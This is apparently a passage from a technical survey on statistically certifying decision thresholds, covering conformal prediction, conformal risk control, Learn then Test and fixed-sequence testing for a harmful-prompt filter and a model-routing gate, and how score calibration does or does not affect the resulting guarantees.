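An operator who has to keep an error rate below a limit can estimate the rate at a given threshold by counting mistakes on labelled prompts, without knowing how often prompts are harmful at each score. But the operator also uses these prompts to choose the threshold, and trying many thresholds and keeping one with few mistakes favours those that happened to do well on that sample. The procedures below allow for this effect without treating the score as a probability.

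### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction divides the labelled data into a part for training the classifier and a held-out part. It then turns each score into a set of labels instead of a verdict. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a procedure that works as follows for the filter:

1. Choose a number that measures how badly a label disagrees with a prompt. This can be S for the label "harmless" and 1 − S for the label "harmful".
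2. Compute the disagreement between each of the n held-out prompts and its true label.
3. Sort these values from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new prompt, output every label whose disagreement is at most q.

With 1,000 held-out prompts and α = 10%, the position is 901. If the value there is 0.62, the output includes "harmful" for scores of at least 0.38 and "harmless" for scores up to 0.62. A prompt with a score of 0.5 gets both labels.

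The output contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose the new prompt and the 1,000 held-out ones are sorted from least to most disagreement with their true labels. If there are no ties, the output contains the new prompt's true label exactly when that prompt is among the first 901. Because the prompts are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be in any of the 1,001 places, so the probability is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, it exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of held-out prompts.

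An operator who wanted to find q without labels would need calibrated scores. Among prompts with a calibrated score of 0.3, the disagreement with the true label is 0.7 for 30% of them and 0.3 for the rest. Combining such figures over all scores would give the distribution of disagreements, and therefore q, but miscalibrated scores would give the wrong q. Split conformal prediction instead computes q from the labelled prompts. The rank argument requires only that the prompts are exchangeable and that nobody adjusted the classifier on the held-out labels, so it holds even if the scores are far too high, far too low or in reverse order.

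The held-out sample can be too small to be useful. With 8 held-out prompts and α = 10%, step 3 requires the ninth of eight values, which doesn't exist. The procedure then outputs both labels for every prompt, so the output always includes the correct label but doesn't show which one it is.

A filter could allow a prompt only when the output excludes "harmful", which here means a score below 0.38. Each harmful prompt it allows is then a case where the output missed the true label, so such prompts make up at most 10% of all traffic on average. If only 1% of traffic is harmful, this guarantee holds even when every harmful prompt gets through. The operator needs the same kind of guarantee for a more relevant error rate.

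### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from missed labels to any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. To limit the miss rate, for example, the operator collects a held-out sample of harmful prompts and assigns a loss of 1 to each one that the filter allows. The rule is to use the highest threshold at which

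n/(n + 1) × R̂(τ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂(τ) is the average loss in the sample and B is the largest possible loss, here 1. With α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the average loss can be at most 0.0991. The filter may therefore allow 99 of the 1,000 harmful prompts, one fewer than the naive count of 100.

The proof explains the correction:

1. Suppose the operator could include the next harmful prompt in the sample and chose the highest threshold with an average loss of at most α over all 1,001 prompts. Under exchangeability, the next prompt is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its expected loss would be at most α.
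2. The operator doesn't know the next prompt's loss, so the term B/(n + 1) counts it as the worst possible. The resulting threshold is the same or lower.
3. Lowering the threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

If the loss is 1 when a set of labels misses the true one and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the same cut-off as split conformal prediction. For independent data whose losses don't tend to jump at the same threshold, the expected loss also stays close to α. It is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is 0.098 in this example.

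The third step fails if a lower threshold can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses of this kind for which the rule's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the operator sets.

They also tested the rule on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, with 1,000 held-out images and a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, this share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have exceeded the limit. Some of that spread comes from the 781 images used to check the result, but much of it comes from differences in the threshold between splits.

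### One threshold from one small sample

A hospital that chooses a threshold once and uses it for years cares about how that threshold performs, not about average performance over all the samples it might have drawn. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual guarantee effectively assumes frequent recalibration on fresh samples, which they consider infeasible in clinics. They trained a classifier to recognise nine types of tissue in images of the colon and applied split conformal prediction with a target of 90%. When each held-out sample had only 10 images, the average over many samples met the target. But 19% of the samples gave sets that contained the true label less than 85% of the time, and a hospital that drew one of these samples would use the resulting threshold for every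 later patient.

Theory predicts almost exactly this figure. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the true coverage for a fixed held-out sample follows a beta distribution when there are no ties. With 10 examples and a target of 90%, the chance of coverage below 85% is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

The same distribution applies to a filter whose threshold is set by conformal risk control on harmful prompts. The table below gives the resulting chances for a 10% limit on the miss rate. Its last two columns show how many held-out harmful prompts may score below the threshold under a marginal guarantee and under a high-probability guarantee with δ = 10%.

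| Harmful prompts in the sample | Chance of a true miss rate above 10% | Chance of a true miss rate above 15% | Most misses, marginal | Most misses, high-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 20% | 0 | No certificate |
| 50 | 43% | 11% | 4 | 1 |
| 200 | 47% | 2% | 19 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 48% | Below 0.001% | 99 | 87 |

A larger sample makes the true rate much less likely to exceed the 10% limit by a wide margin, but even with 1,000 harmful prompts, almost half of all operators would have a rate slightly above it.

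A high-probability guarantee addresses the criticism directly, and Kladny and colleagues note that their argument doesn't generally apply to the two main methods that provide one. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) introduced the older method in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. For each threshold, the operator computes an upper confidence bound, which exceeds the true error rate with probability at least 1 − δ. The operator starts at the most cautious threshold and raises it as long as the bound stays below α.

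This procedure checks many thresholds, but it needs no correction for multiple testing when the error rate can only rise with the threshold, as the miss rate does. Suppose the true miss rate reaches exactly α at some threshold τ*. The operator can choose an unsafe threshold only by moving past τ*, which requires the bound at τ* to be below the true rate there. The guarantee therefore depends only on the bound at τ*, which fails with probability at most δ.

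The drawback is a stricter requirement on the sample. With 1,000 harmful prompts, the operator can accept 87 misses instead of 99, which is the same as running conformal risk control with a limit of 8.8% instead of 10%. Accepting fewer misses means using a lower threshold, so the filter also blocks more harmless prompts. The number of acceptable misses also depends on the bound. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that holds for any bounded loss, it would be only 66. The table uses the exact binomial bound, which Bates and colleagues advise always using when the loss is either 0 or 1.

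Kladny and colleagues consider high-probability guarantees meaningful only for very large samples. That seems too pessimistic for a miss-rate limit of 10%, where 200 harmful prompts are enough and the guarantee lowers the number of allowed misses by five. But it is fair for stricter limits: to certify a miss rate of 1% with δ = 10%, the operator would need at least 230 harmful prompts, none of them scoring below the threshold.

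### A test for the false omission rate

The false omission rate can rise when the threshold falls. If the prompts with the lowest scores include a cluster of well-disguised attacks, a filter that allows only those prompts has a higher rate than one that also allows the ordinary prompts above them. The methods described so far therefore don't cover the false omission rate.

Angelopoulos and colleagues propose handling almost monotone losses by replacing each loss with the highest value it takes at any more cautious setting. This fails for the false omission rate. One can express the limit on that rate as an average loss by giving each allowed harmful prompt a loss of 1 − α, each allowed harmless prompt −α and each blocked prompt 0. The rate is within α exactly when the average is at most zero. The replacement changes −α to 0, because a more cautious filter would have blocked the harmless prompt.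 No negative losses then remain to offset the losses from harmful prompts, so the rule blocks everything.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that doesn't require monotone losses. For each candidate threshold, it tests the null hypothesis that the threshold's true error rate exceeds α. The operator certifies the threshold only if the held-out sample provides strong evidence against this hypothesis. The p-value measures that evidence. It is a number that, if the null hypothesis is true, has at most a 10% chance of being 0.1 or less, at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or less, and so on.

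For the filter, Messoudi and Mansar use an exact binomial test. Suppose that 200 held-out prompts score below the threshold and 3 of them are harmful, so the observed rate is 1.5%. Each allowed prompt is harmful with a probability equal to the true false omission rate. With independent prompts, the number of harmful ones among the 200 therefore follows a binomial distribution. The p-value is the chance of finding 3 or fewer if the true rate were exactly the budget of 5%:

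p = Σ (from k = 0 to 3) C(200, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.009,

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from 200. At δ = 0.10, the threshold passes easily. The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as the number of harmful prompts grows.

| Harmful among 200 allowed | Observed rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.00004 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.009 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.062 |
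| 6 | 3% | 0.124 |

Six harmful prompts are too many to certify the threshold, even though the observed rate of 3% is well below the budget. The result also depends on the test. For 3 harmful prompts among 200, Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of 0.61, so the operator would have to reject a threshold that easily passes the exact test.

This calculation uses the scores only to sort prompts into allowed and blocked. A prompt with a score of 0.001 and one with a score of 0.019 count the same if both are below the threshold. The test also doesn't use the labels of blocked prompts. If labeling costs more than scoring, an operator can therefore score a large random sample and label only the prompts that the highest candidate threshold would allow.

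MAPIE's *Risk Control*, a documentation page for the software library, compares the conditions of the three methods for controlling an error rate.

| Method | What it bounds | Error rate | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | The expected rate | Monotone | Exchangeable |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | The rate of the chosen threshold, with high probability | Monotone | Independent, from one source |
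| Learn then Test | The rate of the chosen threshold, with high probability | Need not be monotone | Independent, from one source |

### Fixed-sequence testing

A single test at level δ has at most a δ chance of passing a bad threshold, but an operator usually tests many thresholds. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that if all M thresholds are bad and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − (1 − δ)^M. For 20 tests at δ = 10%, that is 88%. Tests of different thresholds on one sample are not independent, because a filter with a threshold of 0.05 allows every prompt that a filter with a threshold of 0.02 allows. The chance is therefore usually lower than the formula gives, but it is not guaranteed to be 10% or less.

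The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of M thresholds at level δ/M. With 200 thresholds and δ = 10%, a threshold would pass only if its p-value were at most 0.0005. The threshold with 3 harmful prompts among 200 would fail, since passing would require 0 or 1.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this loss. The operator orders the thresholds before seeing the held-out data, tests each in turn at the full level δ, stops at the first failure, and certifies every threshold that passed. For the filter, the natural order is from low to high. Here is an invented example with a budget of 5% and δ = 0.10.

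| Threshold | Allowed | Harmful | Observed rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0.046 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 15 | 3.8% | 0.150 |
| 0.10 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 0.032 |
| 0.20 | 700 | 33 | 4.7% | 0.41 |

The thresholds 0.01 and 0.02 pass, 0.05 fails, and testing ends there. The operator would use 0.02, which allows more prompts than 0.01.

This works without a correction because the procedure can certify a threshold whose true rate exceeds the budget only if the first such threshold in the order passes. The true rates and the order determine which threshold that is, regardless of the held-out sample, and the chance that it passes is at most δ. The guarantee covers all the certified thresholds at once, so the operator can compare them on the same data and choose whichever is most useful.

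Starting from the highest threshold and working down until one passes can lead to 0.10, which has a p-value of 0.032 and would allow three times as many prompts. But this scan gives every bad threshold a chance to pass, so the argument about the first bad threshold no longer applies. Brom and Weigang (2026) prove in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that the chance of choosing a bad threshold this way is at most δ plus the chance that the two ways of scanning give different answers. An operator can check whether the two scans disagree on one sample, as they do here, but can only estimate how often they would disagree on others. Even agreement on one sample doesn't show that the chosen threshold has at most a δ chance of being bad.

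Choosing the highest threshold whose observed rate is within the budget is worse. In the example, that threshold is 0.20, with an observed rate of 4.7%. Brom and Weigang explain that this rule works only about half the time because it tends to stop where the estimate just meets the budget. The true rate is then also close to the budget, and about as likely to be above it as below. In their simulations, the true rate exceeded the budget on 39% to 53% of samples when the target was hard to meet.

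The candidate thresholds and their order must not depend on the held-out data. Messoudi and Mansar take up to 200 candidates from the scores of a separate sample. Brom and Weigang use the scores in the held-out sample itself, which they describe as common practice, but they acknowledge that this makes the guarantee only approximate.

Fixed-sequence testing can also be applied to systems with several thresholds. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a system that checks medical summaries written by a language model. It shows clinicians sentences from the source that seem both important and missing from the summary. Each of these two judgements has its own threshold. The researchers ordered 441 pairs of thresholds in advance, from those that show the most sentences to those that show the fewest, and tested them in that order.

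They warn against certifying one threshold and then adding the other without testing it, because the second condition can hide omissions that the first would have shown. Adding an untested rule to a filter can cause a similar problem, even if the rule only blocks more prompts. If a filter allows 800 prompts and 20 are harmful, its false omission rate is 2.5%. A new rule that blocks 400 of the harmless prompts would double the rate to 5%.

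### How many labels a certificate needs

The strongest possible evidence for a threshold is a sample in which none of the N allowed prompts is harmful. The p-value is then (1 − α)^N, so the threshold can pass only if

N ≥ ⌈log δ / log(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a budget of 5% and δ = 10%, this gives 45 allowed prompts.

| Risk budget α | δ = 10% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
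| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Reducing the budget tenfold takes about ten times as many labels, while halving δ adds only about 30%. These minimums are enough only if none of the labeled prompts is harmful. With a budget of 5% and δ = 10%, finding one harmful prompt raises the requirement from 45 labels to 77, and finding two raises it to 105. The labeled prompts must also be ones the filter allows. If it allows a fifth of all traffic, the operator has to draw about 1,500 prompts to get 299 allowed ones.

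The minimum affects fixed-sequence testing too. A very low threshold might allow only 10 held-out prompts, so it would fail the test even if all 10 were harmless, and the procedure would stop before reaching any useful threshold. Messoudi and Mansar therefore skip candidates that allow too few held-out prompts to pass the test, and they always require at least 25 allowed prompts.

### When the procedure certifies nothing

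If the first threshold in the order fails, the procedure certifies nothing. This can happen because the sample is too small or because the classifier doesn't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones well enough. If 3% of even the lowest-scoring prompts are harmful, no threshold can meet a budget of 1%. According to MAPIE, risk control can't make up for a model that isn't good enough to reach the target.

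When no threshold can be certified, the operator needs a fallback. Messoudi and Mansar's filter blocks every prompt, and Bedi and colleagues' system would show the clinician the entire source text. Certification often fails under strict budgets. In Messoudi and Mansar's tests, only 10 of 47 combinations of model and data set received a certificate at a budget of 5%.

In Messoudi and Mansar's theorem, δ bounds the probability that the procedure certifies a threshold and that this threshold exceeds the budget. Because the procedure may certify nothing, δ doesn't bound the share of certificates that are wrong.

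Suppose 1,000 operators each test one threshold at δ = 10%. The true false omission rate is just above the budget for 900 of the thresholds and almost zero for the other 100. Up to about 90 of the 900 bad thresholds pass by chance, and all 100 good ones pass. If 90 bad ones pass, 90 of the 190 certificates (47%) are wrong. The guarantee still holds, because each operator with a bad threshold had at most a 10% chance of getting a certificate. If all 1,000 thresholds were slightly over the budget, every certificate issued would be wrong.

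A certificate is more convincing when other evidence suggests that the classifier is good. It is less convincing if the operator tried many models and only this one passed, unless the operator divided δ among them in advance.

### Distorted scores, same certificates

Miscalibration that preserves the order of the scores makes no difference to certification. Suppose we replace every score S with g(S), where g is strictly increasing. Then S < τ exactly when g(S) < g(τ), so a filter with the new scores and the threshold g(τ) allows the same prompts as before. The counts of allowed and harmful prompts in the held-out sample stay the same, and so do the p-values.

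For example, take a perfectly calibrated classifier with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and divide every score by 10. The ECE rises from zero to 0.45, but a certified threshold only moves from 0.2 to 0.02. Temperature scaling is also strictly increasing, so it changes only the threshold's value.

The candidate thresholds have to change with the scores. If the operator tests 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, then divides the scores by 10 and tests the same candidates again, every candidate will allow all the prompts the second time. Candidates taken from the scores of a separate sample adapt to the new scale.

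The result depends on the filter having only two labels. When a model chooses between three or more options, different ways of turning its probabilities into one confidence value can rank inputs differently. One common confidence value is the highest probability. Another is based on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, and is scaled to be 1 when the model is certain and 0 when all the options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives three options the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one message, and 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 for another. The second message has the higher top probability, but its entropy-based confidence is 0.09, compared with 0.37 for the first. Brom and Weigang prove that matching thresholds on these measures always accept the same inputs when there are two options, but may not when there are three or more.

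Even with two labels, a distortion that isn't strictly increasing can change which sets of prompts a threshold can allow. Rounding, the most common case, does this by giving the same value to scores that used to differ. The commercial model Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals. When Brom and Weigang had it sort users' requests by intent, about three quarters of its answers put exactly 1.00 on one option, so no threshold can separate those answers from each other.

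## What miscalibration costs when the threshold is certified

A certified threshold keeps its guarantee however badly calibrated the scores are. If miscalibration still matters, it should reduce the number of inputs the system can let through. In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) looked for this effect in a system that chooses between two models.

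### A gate between two models

The larger model in the study is a random forest, which combines the predictions of 1,500 decision trees. The smaller one is a single tree, which a person can read and audit. A small classifier called the gate routes each input to one of the two models before either runs. An input counts as safe for the single tree if the tree's error exceeds the forest's by no more than a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is negative, the tree's error must be lower than the forest's.

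The gate's score estimates the probability that an input is safe, so a higher score means a safer input, the opposite of the filter's score. The gate routes an input to the single tree when the score is at least t. The error rate to control is the violation rate, the share of routed inputs that are unsafe, which is the counterpart of the filter's false omission rate.

Each of the 35 datasets lists 2,000 ways of configuring a neural network's training, and the two models predict the resulting accuracy. Uddin and colleagues kept 300 examples per dataset as the held-out sample and another 300 for testing. They certified a threshold when an exact binomial bound put its violation rate within the budget at δ = 10%. These are the results for a budget of 20%, with the share of routed inputs averaged over all 35 datasets.

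| Tolerance | Safe inputs | ECE | Median AUC | Inputs routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0% |
| −1.0 | 16% | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0% |
| 0 | 43% | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 0.20 | 0.57 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 74% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 45% |
| 2.0 | 82% | 0.12 | 0.59 | 66% |

The gates with the lowest ECE were also the best at ranking, yet they routed nothing. The share of safe inputs explains far more of the pattern than calibration does.

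### When a budget is within reach

Let π be the share of all inputs that are safe, TPR the share of safe inputs that the gate routes, and FPR the share of unsafe inputs that it routes. The violation rate is

V = (1 − π)FPR / ((1 − π)FPR + πTPR),

and rearranging V ≤ α gives the feasibility condition

TPR / FPR ≥ (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα).

At a tolerance of −1, π is 0.16. With α = 0.2, the ratio must be at least 0.84 × 0.8 / (0.16 × 0.2) = 21. Out of 1,000 inputs, 160 are safe and 840 are unsafe, so a gate that routes 40 of the safe inputs (25%) can route at most 10 of the unsafe ones (1.2%). Uddin and colleagues found no threshold that separated safe from unsafe inputs this well.

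The condition depends on the scores only through TPR and FPR, which are determined by how the gate orders the inputs, not by whether its scores are calibrated. Uddin and colleagues also prove that if TPR/FPR never rises as the gate routes more inputs, an AUC of at least 1 − 1/(2C) ensures that some threshold meets the budget, where C > 1 is the required TPR/FPR ratio. For C = 21, that is an AUC of about 0.98. A lower AUC may still be enough, because AUC summarises all thresholds and the operator needs only one.

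At a tolerance of 0.5, C is about 2.1 and an AUC of 0.76 would ensure success. The median gate had an AUC of only 0.57, but the system still routed 24% of inputs. Uddin and colleagues explain this by saying that a mediocre gate can still pick out a small group of very safe inputs. But the procedure certified a threshold on 14 of the 35 datasets, so it routed about 61% of inputs on those and none on the rest. That is not a small group, so a simpler explanation is more likely, namely that most inputs in those 14 datasets were safe to begin with.

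The same caution applies to the result at the loosest tolerance. On average, 18% of inputs are unsafe, which is within the 20% budget, so the average dataset needs no gate. Routing everything gives a ratio of 1, above the required 0.88. The system still did not route everything, partly because the datasets differ and partly because certification requires a margin. With 300 held-out inputs, routing all of them passes the test only if at most 50 (16.7%) are unsafe.

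### How often the budget held

On the test data, the certified thresholds exceeded their budgets at the following rates. Each case is one dataset at one tolerance.

| Budget | Cases that routed something | Cases over budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 | 7 | 21% |
| 20% | 66 | 8 | 12% |
| 30% | 82 | 6 | 7% |
| 50% | 112 | 8 | 7% |

Uddin and colleagues call these figures broadly consistent with δ = 10%, except at the strictest budgets. At a 5% budget, 36% of the certificates were wrong. But δ bounds the probability that the procedure issues a wrong certificate, not the share of certificates that are wrong, so the denominator should include the cases in which it certified nothing. With 35 datasets and six tolerances, there were 210 cases at each budget, and the 7 wrong certificates at the 5% budget are 3% of those. Leaving out the cases without a certificate can make a valid procedure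 look invalid, especially at strict budgets, where many of the certificates go to borderline cases.

The observed violation rate is noisy when the test set is small. If the gate routes 50 test inputs and its true violation rate is 9%, the observed rate will often exceed 10% by chance.

The order of the search is a more serious problem, because it weakens the guarantee. Uddin and colleagues justify their search by fixed-sequence testing, but that method stops at the first failure. Their search starts with the threshold that routes the most inputs and continues past every failure until some threshold passes. If a gate's scores are uninformative and just over 20% of inputs are unsafe, every threshold slightly exceeds a 20% budget. Routing all 300 held-out inputs then has about an 8% chance of passing the test, and routing only the 11 with the highest scores has about a 9% chance. The chance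 that at least one of these two thresholds passes is about 16%, and the search can try up to 300 thresholds.

The published rates don't show how much each of these causes contributed. With a neural network as the expensive model, 10% of cases exceeded the 10% budget and 17% exceeded the 20% budget. On 22 other datasets, on subjects from housing to robotics, none of 35 cases exceeded the 10% budget and one of 38 exceeded the 20% budget. The flaw in the search therefore did little visible harm on those datasets, but the proof doesn't support the stated δ.

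Two simpler rules did much worse. The first routed every input with a gate score of at least 0.5, and it exceeded the 20% budget in 74% of cases. Even a perfectly calibrated gate would ensure only that at most half of the inputs routed by this rule are unsafe, so a 50% budget is the fair test. The rule exceeded that budget in 36% of cases, so the gates' scores must often have overstated safety.

The second rule predicted how much worse the single tree would be and used conformal prediction to put an upper limit on the difference. It routed an input to the tree when this limit was within the tolerance. Limits that hold for 80% of all inputs may not hold for 80% of the inputs that look safest, and this rule exceeded the 20% budget in 56% of cases. A more flexible prediction model raised this rate to 72%.

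### What recalibration changed

Uddin and colleagues had already applied Platt scaling to their gates, so the ECE in the first table was measured after scaling. They then recalibrated the scores on separate data, using three methods, and repeated the certification with a budget of 20%.

| Further recalibration | ECE, tolerance 1.0 | Routed, tolerance 0.5 | Routed, tolerance 1.0 | Routed, tolerance 2.0 |
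|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 24.3% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Beta scaling | 0.060 | 24.3% | 42.1% | 65.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.071 | 24.3% | 42.1% | 64.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.048 | 21.6% | 39.8% | 62.2% |

Beta scaling cut the ECE from 0.18 to 0.06. That may be about as low as the estimate can go, because with 300 test examples in ten equally full bins, noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated gate an ECE of about 0.06. Yet the gate didn't route more inputs. The main text reports that the share routed changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points, which holds for beta and temperature scaling, but isotonic regression lowered the share by up to 4.8 points.

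It is odd that beta and temperature scaling changed anything. Both normally preserve the order of the scores, and the candidate thresholds came from the held-out scores, so the certified threshold should have routed exactly the same inputs, as it apparently did at a tolerance of 0.5. Uddin and colleagues suggest that recalibration removed some borderline inputs by lowering their scores, but an order-preserving change also lowers the threshold, so those inputs stay in.

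The averages suggest a different explanation. The average share of inputs routed fell by 2.5 points over 35 datasets, which is equivalent to a fall of 87.5 points on one dataset. At a tolerance of 1.0, the average violation rate also fell, from 9.1% to 8.5%, or about 21 points if confined to one dataset. Both changes would fit a single dataset on which the gate routed nearly nine tenths of the inputs before recalibration, with a violation rate slightly over the budget, and none afterward. This could happen if recalibration did not preserve the order of the scores. When a gate ranks hardly better than chance, a curve fitted to a few hundred examples may be flat, or may slope downward and reverse the ranking.

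Isotonic regression also loses inputs in a more familiar way, by giving whole groups of them the same score. Suppose the 200 held-out prompts with the lowest scores in the filter example include 3 harmful ones, and the next 100 include 7. With a 5% budget and δ = 10%, the first 200 pass the test with a p-value of 0.009. But if the rate of harm in the fitting data happened to be no higher in the second group than in the first, isotonic regression merges the two. The filter must then allow all 300 prompts or none, and they fail the test because 10 harmful prompts among 300 give a p-value of 0.11.

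The exception for tied scores is easy to overlook. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, state that isotonic regression and histogram binning leave the set of accepted inputs unchanged because they preserve order. This is exactly true only for strictly increasing changes, and they also warn against histogram binning because it makes the choice among tied inputs effectively random. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes the exception in a similar result about picking the best of several answers. There, strictly increasing recalibration can change the pick only if scores are tied.

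Computer arithmetic can create ties between probabilities even when the formula that produces them is strictly increasing. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) describes LIRICAL, a program that ranks possible diagnoses of rare diseases by a likelihood ratio and converts each ratio into a probability. The ratios can exceed 10²⁹, so in 80% of cases the probability is at the top of its range. In 28% of cases the gap between the probabilities of the two leading diagnoses is numerically zero. A rule that acts on the gap between the two leading diagnoses works well with the ratios but poorly with the probabilities, although the conversion preserves every rank.

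### When better calibration would help

Uddin and colleagues still recommend recalibration. They argue that a miscalibrated gate forces the procedure to use extreme thresholds, which are more sensitive to noise. But if recalibration keeps the inputs in the same order, it changes only the threshold's value, not which inputs are routed or the counts used to compute the certificate.

They also say that a perfectly calibrated gate has a violation rate of 1 − t at threshold t, so the procedure should choose a threshold near 1 − α. But the violation rate, like the filter's false omission rate, depends on the mean score rather than the cut-off. It is 1 minus the mean score of the routed inputs. Those inputs all score at least t, so the rate is at most 1 − t, and a threshold well below 1 − α may meet the budget and route more inputs.

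The gates' ranking of inputs limited how many they could route. At a tolerance of 1.0, 74% of inputs were safe, but the system routed 45%. Rabanser and Papernot found that ranking also limited image classifiers that answer only when they are confident. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of three networks but left their ranking of right and wrong answers about as far from perfect as before. Averaging five separately trained networks came closest to a perfect ranking because it changes which answers rank highest.

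Miscalibration hurts a classifier's performance when it changes how inputs are ranked, which can happen when it differs between groups. For example, a filter's scores might be accurate for prompts in one language but far too high for harmless prompts in another.

| Language | Score | Prompts | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 300 | 6 |
| First | 0.20 | 200 | 40 |
| Second | 0.30 | 300 | 6 |
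| Second | 0.90 | 200 | 180 |

With a budget of 5%, the filter can allow only the 300 prompts that score 0.02. Raising the threshold above 0.20 gives a false omission rate of 9.2%, and raising it above 0.30 gives 6.5%. No order-preserving recalibration can change this. But recalibrating each language separately would change the scores of 0.30 to 0.02, and the filter could then allow 600 prompts with a false omission rate of 2%. Miscalibration halved the usable traffic, even though any certificate for the original threshold would have been valid.

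### Prediction sets with many labels

With more than two labels, even temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose a classifier gives one photograph a probability of 0.60 for its top label and 0.10 for each of four others, and gives a second photograph 0.55 and 0.45 for two labels. At a temperature of 2, the first photograph's top probability falls to 0.38 and the second's only to 0.53, so their order reverses. This happens because flattening the probabilities moves more weight away from the top label when many labels share the rest.

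Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, measured what this does to conformal prediction sets. They compared three ways of scoring the disagreement between an input and a label:

- **LAC** uses 1 minus the label's probability, as in the two-label procedure described earlier.
- **APS** sorts the labels from most to least probable and adds up the probabilities down to and including the label in question. It aims to make the sets cover hard inputs as reliably as easy ones.
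- **RAPS** adds a penalty to the APS score for labels far down the order, which keeps the sets smaller.

Dabah and Tirer tested seven combinations of a network and a collection of photographs, with 10, 100 or 1,000 labels. In each of 100 random splits, they used a tenth of the validation photographs to fit the temperature and usually another tenth as the held-out sample. They aimed for 90% of the sets to contain the true label, and the average rate stayed within 0.1 percentage points of that target with and without temperature scaling. This is expected from the rank argument for conformal prediction, because they fitted the temperature on separate data.

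The sets themselves changed considerably. The table shows the results for APS. The class gap is the average distance from 90%, in percentage points, among the 5% of classes furthest from it.

| Photographs and network | Temperature | Labels per set, before → after | Class gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 6.3 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 1.18 | 10.1 → 19.3 | 14.2 → 12.2 |
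| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 5.3 → 9.1 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.47 | 4.3 → 6.5 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 1.0 → 1.1 | 5.0 → 2.4 |

Better calibrated probabilities thus gave larger sets, in one case nearly twice as large, but spread the errors more evenly over the classes. LAC's sets barely changed in size, going from 1.62 labels to 1.57 on CIFAR-100 with ResNet50. They were much smaller than the APS sets, but their class gap after scaling was 12.9 points, compared with 9.0 for APS.

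The sets grow because flattening lowers the APS cut-off by less than it lowers the summed probabilities of a typical photograph's leading labels. The cut-off comes from a photograph with one overwhelmingly probable label, which flattening hardly affects. A typical photograph's leading labels lose more probability, so its set needs more labels to reach the cut-off. Dabah and Tirer prove a version of this, assuming that the same photograph sets the cut-off before and after scaling. By their theorem, the median photograph in CIFAR-100 with ResNet50 should get a larger set at any temperature between 1.25 and 4.81, a range that includes the fitted 1.52.

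At still higher temperatures, the sets shrink again and the class gap widens. Average set size peaked at a temperature of 1.80 for one network on ImageNet and 3.40 for one on CIFAR-10. Dabah and Tirer therefore advise using two temperatures, one to calibrate the probabilities that users see and another to set the balance between small sets and even coverage across classes.

*Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested six calibration methods, including some that act during training, on a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100. All six reduced the ECE, from 8.8% to between 3.0% and 4.4%. The prediction sets contained the true label 90% of the time with or without calibration, but the average APS set grew from 4.9 labels to 6.7 with temperature scaling and to 12.5 with mixup, which trains on blended photographs. For LAC, the researchers saw no clear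 relation between calibration and set size.

They also did the opposite, making a network overconfident by lowering the temperature. Lowering it from 1.3 to 0.5 cut one network's average set on ImageNet from 20 labels to 5. Below about 0.2 the sets grew again, because many small probabilities were rounded to zero and those labels could no longer be distinguished. Xi and colleagues' theorem shows only that an upper limit on the average set size falls with the temperature, though they present it as proof that the average size itself falls. Dabah and Tirer's peak shows that the size can rise as the temperature falls.

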